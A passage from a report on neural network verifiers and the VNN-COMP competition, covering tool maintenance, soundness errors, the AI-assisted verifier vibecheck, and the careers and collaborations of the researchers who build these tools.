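| PyRAT | 3rd in 2023 | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | entered in 2023 | 8th | 2nd | 4th | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | entered in 2020, 2021 and 2023 | 5th | 5th | 5th | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | – | 7th | 4th | 6th | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | entered every year | 4th | 6th | 11th | 489.3 |
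| Marabou | entered from 2021, 2nd in 2023 | 3rd | – | – | – |
| MN-BaB | 2nd in 2022 | – | – | – | – |
| VeriNet | 2nd in 2021, 3rd in 2022 | – | – | – | – |
| ERAN, OVAL-BaB, Venus | entered in 2020 and 2021 | – | – | – | – |

A missing entry doesn't always mean that a group has dropped its tool. Marabou last competed in 2024, but its developers built PICID on it in 2025 and published their method for reusing conflicts between queries in 2026. The tools in the last three rows have been absent since 2021 or 2022, and there is little sign that their groups still develop them.

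### Who does the upkeep

Most of the surviving university tools have a professor who enters them in the competition every year while the students change. Huan Zhang does this for alpha-beta-CROWN, Matthias Althoff for CORA and Taylor Johnson for NNV. Apart from Johnson, only Samuel Sasaki worked on both the 2024 and the 2026 NNV entries. The NNV repository also lists a change in January 2026, half a year before the competition, so the group doesn't work on the tool only near deadlines. NeuralSAT depends on fewer people, since ThanhVu Nguyen and Hai Duong made every entry from 2024 to 2026 by themselves.

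Institute staff work on PyRAT. Augustin Lemesle, Tristan Le Gall and Julien Lehmann worked on all three entries, and Lehmann stayed on the team in 2026 after moving to the software company OCamlPro.

Stanley Bak supervises nnenum, but its competition entries come from his students' copies of the code. Ali Arjomandbigdeli's copy was used in 2024 and 2025, and a new one by Doug Wehbe in 2026. The 2026 team added some support for residual connections, but nnenum's score fell from 48% of the maximum in 2024 to 20% in 2026, partly because the competition had added benchmarks that it wasn't entered in.

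Universities give little reward for maintaining tools, because repairing a program usually doesn't lead to a paper as developing a new method does. Since 2025, the symposium that hosts the competition has given teams some credit by publishing short papers in which they describe their entries.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a team has changed its tool. A commit number identifies a version of the code and changes whenever the code does. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. list the same commit for NeuralSAT in 2025 and 2026. If both are right, the team entered the same code twice and fell from second place to fourth. But the number could be left over from the previous year's text. CORA's entries for 2024 and 2025 also share a commit, although they link to different repositories and only the 2025 description includes a method for narrowing down the unsafe inputs. The repeated number is therefore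 weak evidence that NeuralSAT was unchanged.

### What wears tools out

Even a finished tool needs updating when file formats change. The organisers want to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 from 2027, and the 2022 versions of VeriNet and MN-BaB won't be able to read benchmarks in that format without a new parser. The format's designers have made adding one easier by publishing parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml.

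Limits in the old format also made some networks more complicated. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no sines or cosines, so the researchers who proposed a power grid benchmark built these functions into the network. Any tool entered on that benchmark then had to handle them, and in 2024 only alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT answered any of its queries. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that the field has put efficient algorithms first and neglected the languages for stating properties.

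Dependence on paid software is another weakness. Developers listed the commercial solver Gurobi as required or optional for six of the 13 tools in 2026, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB. Gurobi is free for academics, but companies have to pay. Nobody without the licences can rerun those results exactly, and a new version of either product may break an old tool. Vanderbilt's n2v needs no licence and scored 984.5 in its first year, not far behind NNV.

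PyRAT doesn't need a paid solver, but its source code is closed, so outsiders could not repair it if CEA stopped maintaining it. By contrast, anyone can still copy and fix VeriNet.

### Rerunning the results

Recent competition results are fairly easy to check. The organisers publish the raw results and the scoring scripts, and the report gives a commit for nearly every tool. In 2026 they also released their evaluation platform, so a lab can run the whole competition on its own server. The time limits for all 30 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so rerunning one tool takes about six days at most. The 2020 results are much harder to reproduce because each team used its own machine.

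Rerunning a benchmark doesn't show how well a tool works on a new problem, because the developers choose its settings for each benchmark. In a 2024 study led from Leiden University, Matthias König, Annelot Bosman, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn ran CPU and GPU verifiers as an ordinary user would, on local robustness queries about 79 networks. No tool was best on all the networks, and tools often solved queries that others missed.

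They measured this with the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every possible order of adding the tools to a collection. Suppose tool A solves 60 queries, tool B solves 50, and together they solve 80. A adds 60 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 45. B adds 50 or 20, so its value is 35. B ranks below A but is clearly worth having, because it solves 20 queries that A doesn't.

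A user whose verifier times out has good reason to try a second one, even though alpha-beta-CROWN got the highest possible score, 1,200, in the regular track of the 2024 competition, according to Brix and colleagues. That score means that no other tool earned more points on any benchmark, but others may still have solved queries that it missed. The Leiden study can't show how large the gaps between tools are today, because it tested only local robustness and used older versions of the tools.

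Before verifiers shared an input format, trying a second one took a lot of work. In 2021 David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia released DNNV, a framework that translates a network and a property into the form each verifier expects. It also replaces some layers with equivalent ones that more verifiers accept. They reported that DNNV raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could run from 30% to 74%.

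DNNV depends on every tool it connects, so its maintainers have to follow changes in all of them. Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv*, a page in an index of open-source software, lists eight code contributors. Shriver's related tool DNNF turns a property into extra layers, so that any standard attack can search for a violation. Its code last changed in August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *dnnf*.

Shriver returned to the competition in 2026 without a university affiliation. His new verifier, Agate, came last with a score of 0. It transforms the problem much as DNNF does, but puts all the subproblems into a single network. It runs an attack in parallel with interval bounds and input splitting.

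### Wrong answers

The organisers count every answer that is wrong or that reports a violation without a valid violating input. These are the counts for the regular track:

| Tool | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | 955 |
| Marabou | 403 | – |
| NeuralSAT | 281 | 94 |
| CORA | 101 | 1 |
| nnenum | 2 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | – | 2 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
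| PyRAT, NNV | 0 | 0 |
| vibecheck, n2v, Bright | – | 0 |

Many of these answers reflect bugs or formatting errors rather than false claims about a network. Agate's large count comes at least partly from a last-minute bug, since fixed by Shriver, that spoiled the violating inputs it reported. In 2024 NeuralSAT and CORA lost points for correct answers in the wrong format. Of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, 47 have a violation. NeuralSAT got credit for 138 proofs and no violations, and received 46 penalties. With the right format it would probably have answered 184 queries, as many as PyRAT. It scored 0 for the whole track and came last, although the organisers later added corrected results to their report.

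The 2026 error counts amount to about 3% of NeuralSAT's answers and 4% of nnenum's. It is unclear how serious these errors are because Ladner and colleagues don't separate false answers from faulty violating inputs.

A tool loses 150 points for each wrong answer, but its score on a benchmark can't fall below 0, so NeuralSAT's −5,520 points on ACAS Xu counted as 0. This floor limits the penalty for formatting errors, but also for unsound answers. Marabou came third in 2024 despite 403 penalties, presumably because most of them fell on a few benchmarks.

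At least one of Marabou's faults that year was a real soundness error. On the vision transformers, it computed DeepPoly-style bounds and passed the rest of the problem to Gurobi, which could report no violation when one existed. The alpha-beta-CROWN team found the error.

A count of 0 is only limited evidence that a tool is sound, as SobolBox shows. Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar designed it to treat the network as a black box. It runs the network on many evenly spread inputs, pushes the most extreme outputs further with standard optimisation methods, and answers UNSAT if the range it has found doesn't break the property. On the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), it would find outputs up to 2 and correctly answer UNSAT for y ≤ 2.5. It would give the same answer if the network had a narrow spike above 2.5 that the search missed. Das calls these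 answers unsound. The organisers still accepted 204 of its UNSAT answers in 2026, and it made at most two mistakes.

Benchmarks with known answers test soundness better. The SAT ReLU networks, which encode logic formulas, avoid the flaw in the original hardness proof. They have a second output that is positive unless every input is 0 or 1, and a violation must keep that output at 0 or below. The networks have only one hidden layer, so they can't reveal errors in a verifier's code for convolutions or transformers. The 2024 SoundnessBench paper reported that its benchmark, which contains hidden violations, had exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

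A verifier can also test itself. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, runs real inputs through the network and checks that the resulting values lie within its computed bounds. If a bug made it compute an upper bound of 1.5 for y in the example, running the input (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because y is 2 there.

### Rounding and the 2026 check

Two tools can also disagree because of rounding, even if neither has a bug. The order of additions affects the rounding, so a neuron that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can exceed an upper limit of 0.6 in one program and stay within it in another.

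Since 2026 the organisers have rejected violating inputs that lie even slightly outside the permitted region. They also run every reported violation with one fixed version of the same software, on a CPU rather than a GPU, which makes their verdicts repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline violation may still disappear in other software, because the reference run also rounds its numbers.

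In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) check the program that runs the network instead of its mathematical model. They wrote 912 examples in C and tested eight general software verifiers on them, which solved only about a tenth on average. Proofs that include rounding are therefore still not feasible for most networks.

### vibecheck

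Bak and Wehbe built vibecheck, the newest of the leading tools, in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", developing software by telling an AI system what to do instead of writing the code oneself.

The tool solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular queries in 2026, 56 fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN, and got 97% of alpha-beta-CROWN's score. It also came second in the extended track, with 574 of 600 points. Bak and Wehbe's other entry, nnenum, came eleventh.

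Most of vibecheck's methods come from the literature. It combines zonotopes, star sets, an MILP solver and adjustable slopes like those of alpha-CROWN. Its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new". So the AI had to implement known methods quickly and make them work together, which had taken several groups years, but it didn't need to invent a better way to verify networks.

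Verification suits this way of working because an agent can test each change on thousands of public queries from earlier years. It can confirm a violation by running the network and compare its proofs with other tools' answers. But the competition reuses many of these benchmarks, so a good score may overstate how well this tool, or any of the other leading tools, would do on new ones.

The result affects whether older tools are worth maintaining. An agent could add a parser for the new format to VeriNet or rewrite CORA without MATLAB, which might revive tools whose student developers have left. But if a group can build a strong verifier from scratch in two months, it has less reason to repair an old one. Good benchmarks and clear descriptions of the methods may then be more worth preserving than the code.

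Nobody yet knows whether vibecheck will be easy to maintain, as it has competed only once. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, list problems that developers report with vibe coding, including code that becomes harder to maintain or needs constant rewriting. However, vibecheck's developers can use the same kind of agent to make repairs.

In the regular track, which included SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, vibecheck had no recorded wrong answers, while alpha-beta-CROWN had one and nnenum had 58. Human authorship doesn't guarantee correct code. But the organisers accepted 1,947 UNSAT answers from vibecheck, and for most of them the only evidence is that no tool found a violation. Agreement with alpha-beta-CROWN adds less support than it seems to, because both tools rely on similar bounds and could share a mistake.

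Bak also helps run VNN-COMP. The competition's website lists him and Johnson as the general chairs for 2026, and both entered two tools. The scoring is automatic and the result files are public, so anyone who suspects bias can recalculate the ranking.

Proof certificates, such as those that Marabou and PICID produce, would remove most concerns about who or what wrote a verifier's code, because a user would need to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller than the verifier. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

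The alternative is to prove that the verifier's code is correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof for a verifier would have to cover more than security, showing that every bound is mathematically valid and remains valid after rounding, including in the parts that run on a graphics processor.

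## Who trained whom, and where the researchers went

A verifier usually lasts only as long as someone with a secure post maintains it, so its survival depends heavily on where the students who write the code find jobs. Most of these students began with techniques their supervisors had used for years, which explains some of the verifiers' methods.

### Stanford and the Hebrew University

David Dill supervised Clark Barrett's doctorate at Stanford, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Clark Wayne Barrett*. In his thesis, *Checking Validity of Quantifier-Free Formulas in Combinations of First-Order Theories* (2003), Barrett introduced the technique now known as SMT, according to Stanford University's *Clark Barrett*. He then taught at New York University, where six students completed doctorates under him, and returned to Stanford in 2016.

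Guy Katz arrived at Stanford the same year. According to the Young Academy of Europe, he had written his doctoral thesis with David Harel at the Weizmann Institute, and Barrett hosted him as a postdoctoral researcher until 2017. Reluplex has five authors, including Dill, his former student Barrett and Barrett's postdoc Katz. Dill, now retired, received an award for Reluplex in 2024 from the main conference on computer-aided verification, according to Stanford University's *David Dill*.

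Haoze Wu started a doctorate with Barrett in 2018, after a degree in mathematics and philosophy, and co-wrote the first Marabou paper in 2019. According to *CV Haoze Wu*, Wu also mentored a master's student at the Hebrew University, so the two groups behind Marabou shared both code and students. Wu finished the doctorate in 2024 and took a post at Amherst College, which mainly teaches undergraduates.

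Wu continued to work on Marabou at Amherst. The 2026 paper on reusing conflicts between queries (Elsaleh et al.) has four authors, two in Jerusalem and two at Amherst. One of the Amherst pair, Liam Davis, was an undergraduate. A small college can evidently help develop a verifier if a larger group shares the code.

### ETH Zurich

Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev jointly supervised Gagandeep Singh, who finished his doctorate in 2020 and moved to Illinois. Their earlier work with him on program analysis led directly to DeepZ and DeepPoly. Mark Müller, the first author of PRIMA, came from aerospace engineering and worked with Airbus, Porsche and Mercedes during his doctorate, according to LogicStar's *Mark Müller*.

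### The people behind CROWN

Cho-Jui Hsieh supervised Huan Zhang and Zhouxing Shi at the University of California, Los Angeles. Hsieh describes his field as algorithms and optimisation for large-scale machine learning. This may help explain why CROWN relied on matrix multiplication and later also on gradient steps, while the Stanford researchers started from the simplex method.

The other two leading developers trained elsewhere. Shiqi Wang wrote a thesis called "Efficient Neural Network Verification Using Branch and Bound" under Suman Jana at Columbia, and Kaidi Xu earned a doctorate at Northeastern University. In January 2021 Zhang moved to Carnegie Mellon as a postdoctoral researcher with Zico Kolter. Kolter did not co-author alpha-CROWN, which came out that year, but he did co-author beta-CROWN, which followed a few months later. The tool therefore brought together two groups that had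 developed fast linear bounds separately in 2017 and 2018.

Zhang left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in August 2023, according to the university's *Huan Zhang*, and trained a new team there. Xu and Shi both list competition wins from 2021 to 2024 and none later. The tool kept winning without them, so by then it no longer depended on most of its creators.

### Control systems, Oxford and Imperial

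Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak both trained at Illinois before they built NNV and nnenum elsewhere. Hoang-Dung Tran, who was first author on the star-set paper, was Johnson's student at Vanderbilt when it was written. Illinois has since hired Singh, Zhang and Sasa Misailovic, a former member of Vechev's group, so people from three of the older research fields have worked there.

Marta Kwiatkowska's former Oxford colleagues went on to train other researchers. Wenjie Ruan, who developed DeepGO with her and Xiaowei Huang, co-supervised Ronghui Mu at Lancaster University. Mu then worked for Huang in Liverpool and now lectures at the University of Exeter, according to Mu's page *About Me*. Mu researches testing and verification, including work on video and three-dimensional scans.

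At Imperial, Alessio Lomuscio worked with Elena Botoeva and Panagiotis Kouvaros on Venus and supervised Patrick Henriksen, who wrote VeriNet. Botoeva has since moved to the University of Kent.

### Where the first authors went

The table lists one person for each of 14 tools, the first-named author on a paper about it. It includes only people whose position appears on their own page, an employer's page or a competition entry. It leaves out Oxford's engineering group, VeriNet and NNV. It probably overstates how many researchers stay in universities, because people in companies have less reason to maintain a public page.

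| Outcome | Number | People and the tools they wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty post, began a new tool | 4 | Katz (Reluplex), Singh (DeepPoly), Botoeva (Venus), Bak (nnenum) |
| Faculty post, kept developing the same tool | 2 | Haoze Wu (Marabou 2.0), Zhang (CROWN) |
| Faculty post, moved partly or mostly to other subjects | 3 | Huang (DLV), Xu (alpha-CROWN), Shi (GenBaB) |
| Research post or studies in the same university group | 2 | Gehr (AI2), Duong (NeuralSAT) |
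| Industrial laboratory | 1 | Wang (Neurify) |
| Founded a company | 1 | Müller (PRIMA) |
| Public institute | 1 | Lemesle (PyRAT) |

Researchers who took faculty posts often built a new tool, and the old one then declined. Marabou replaced Reluplex, ERAN became outdated in Zurich while Singh built new tools at Illinois, and Botoeva started Bright after Venus was no longer entered in competitions. Bak is the exception, since his students still enter nnenum in competitions.

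Singh, a new professor, lists 14 current research topics. One is neural network verification, and three mention large language models.

SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* includes a list of 19 former doctoral students and postdocs of Vechev's group. Because it covers people who left for companies as well as those who stayed in universities, it avoids some of the bias in the first sample:

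| Post | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Founder or co-founder of a company | 8 |
| Other post in a company | 4 |
| Faculty post | 4 |
| Other university research post | 3 |

Müller counts as a founder here, although he was also a postdoctoral researcher in Zurich. Many of the 19 worked on subjects other than neural networks, such as computer networks and quantum programming, so the figures cover the whole laboratory.

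AI2 was the laboratory's first neural network verifier. Of the researchers who created it, Timon Gehr stayed as a senior scientist, Dana Drachsler-Cohen joined the Technion in Israel, Matthew Mirman founded anarchy.ai, and Petar Tsankov became chief executive of LatticeFlow, which he founded with Pavol Bielik. None of these jobs depended on maintaining AI2, which the group had already replaced with DeepZ and DeepPoly.

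SRI Lab says that LatticeFlow works on robust AI, LogicStar on AI agents for code, and Invariant Labs on safe and secure AI agents. LatticeFlow seems closest to the group's research on robustness, but SRI Lab doesn't mention proofs in any of these descriptions. Müller, LogicStar's chief technology officer, contributed to MN-BaB, which last competed in 2022. Imperial's spinout, Safe Intelligence, stayed closer to verification at first.

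Kaidi Xu moved from Drexel University in Philadelphia to City University of Hong Kong in 2025. According to the university's page *Professor Kaidi XU*, his research still includes formal verification, along with practical attacks and methods for measuring a model's uncertainty.

### When people move, do their methods move too?

At Oxford, Min Wu worked with Kwiatkowska and Huang on DLV and on the game-based search for adversarial images. After submitting a thesis on provable robustness in October 2019, Wu stayed in the group to work on explaining language-processing models, according to *Min Wu*, a page from that time. Wu then became a postdoc with Barrett at Stanford and co-authored Marabou 2.0.

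Min Wu continued to work on explanations at Stanford, writing VeriX (2023) with Haoze Wu and Barrett. VeriX uses a verifier to explain a network's decisions. The Oxford search methods did not carry over to Marabou 2.0. Haoze Wu and colleagues list seven ways it computes bounds, none of which uses a Lipschitz constant or a grid of test points. DLV, which Min Wu helped develop at Oxford, isn't among the 2026 competition entries.

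In another case, a method did move. In 2021 Haoze Wu was an intern at VMware Research, where Singh was one of three mentors. Together with Barrett and the other mentors, they wrote the study of the Decima job scheduler, which is also the source of forward-backward analysis in Marabou. The example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows the basic idea for the query y ≥ 2.5:

1. Going forwards, the verifier finds that each ReLU returns at most 2.
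2. Going backwards from the query, it finds that the two outputs must add up to at least 2.5, so each must be at least 0.5. Both ReLUs are therefore active.
3. Going forwards again with both ReLUs active, it gets y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. No violation exists, and the verifier didn't have to split any cases.

Marabou also adopted DeepPoly's bounds, so the method outlasted ERAN, the tool where it was first implemented. In 2022 Wu, Barrett, Katz and the master's student from Jerusalem published a way to improve DeepPoly's back-substitution step.

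Joint work on MTL-IBP by Rudy Bunel, Pawan Kumar and Alessandro De Palma links Oxford's engineering group to DeepMind and Imperial. Their Oxford tool, OVAL-BaB, is no longer entered in competitions. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses its rule for choosing splits, although nobody from Oxford co-wrote the beta-CROWN paper.

Methods can spread between groups without a shared researcher. NeuralSAT's developers use the auto_LiRPA library without having worked with the people who wrote it, and DeepPoly's format spread mainly through its paper. A shared researcher seems to matter more when a method is hard to copy from a description, or when two groups want to apply their tools to the same problem.

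### Rivals who write together

The annual competition gives the groups another regular reason to work together. Nine people from eight universities and institutes wrote the 2026 report, and one of them also works for VMware Research. Six of the nine were on teams that entered a tool, and those teams submitted seven of the 13 entries. The lists by Ladner and colleagues show that no member of the winning alpha-beta-CROWN team was an author. Haoze Wu of the Marabou team helped write the report, although Marabou didn't compete.

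Some organisers also do research with competitors. Christopher Brix of RWTH Aachen University, the first author of the 2024 competition report, co-wrote the BICCOS paper with Zhang's group that year.

Rival developers also build benchmarks together. Xu, Zhang and Singh wrote NN4SysBench, a set of verification problems from computer systems, with Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon and others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Wei, Tianhao*. Zhouxing Shi has a joint paper with Katz. These collaborations make recent work harder to assign to a single group and help explain why the leading tools now have so much in common.

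### Language models: why some moved and others stayed

Researchers list their topics online more often than they explain why they chose them, so their motives are partly guesswork. Wang's change of topic is the clearest. After a doctorate on verification, Wang joined Amazon's cloud business in May 2022 and led research on the robustness of CodeWhisperer, a language model that writes code. Wang and colleagues there developed ReCode, which tests whether such models still produce correct code after small changes to the prompt. This resembles checking local robustness, but ReCode relies on testing and provides no proof. Wang attributes both kinds of work to a general interest in the reliability of machine learning.

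Singh says he wants to replace methods justified only because "IT WORKS" with ones that have a sound theoretical basis. He applies this aim to language models too, for example with his group's SynCode, which makes a model write code that follows a given grammar. This kind of guarantee doesn't require bounding a huge network, because a program can restrict the model's choices at each step.

Haoze Wu also uses language models to do verification. Wu argues that programs for logical reasoning "struggle with scalability and abstract high-level reasoning", and hopes that machine learning can help with both. In Lemur, which Wu developed with Barrett and Nina Narodytska, a language model suggests facts about a program and a conventional verifier checks them, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Barrett now also works on AI-assisted formal verification, according to Stanford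 University's page *Clark Barrett*.

Vechev moved further from verifiers. *Research areas*, from INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute where he also does research, includes 2025 papers by him on the MathArena tests, on a quantum simulator, and on applying adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, to language models. Shi lists both language model alignment and formal verification as interests, and has published on jailbreaks and on the stability of controllers.

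Katz and Zhang still work mainly on verification. According to the Young Academy of Europe, Katz does so because he thinks systems with learned components will soon dominate much of everyday life, so someone has to ensure that they are correct. His funding includes a European Research Council grant awarded in 2023 and support from Airbus. Zhang won a US National Science Foundation award for early-career researchers in 2026.

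Younger researchers are still joining the field. In *My Research Journey*, one describes choosing verification because companies were deploying neural networks in cars, hospitals and courts much faster than anyone could check them, and compares the work to certifying a bridge that already looks sturdy.
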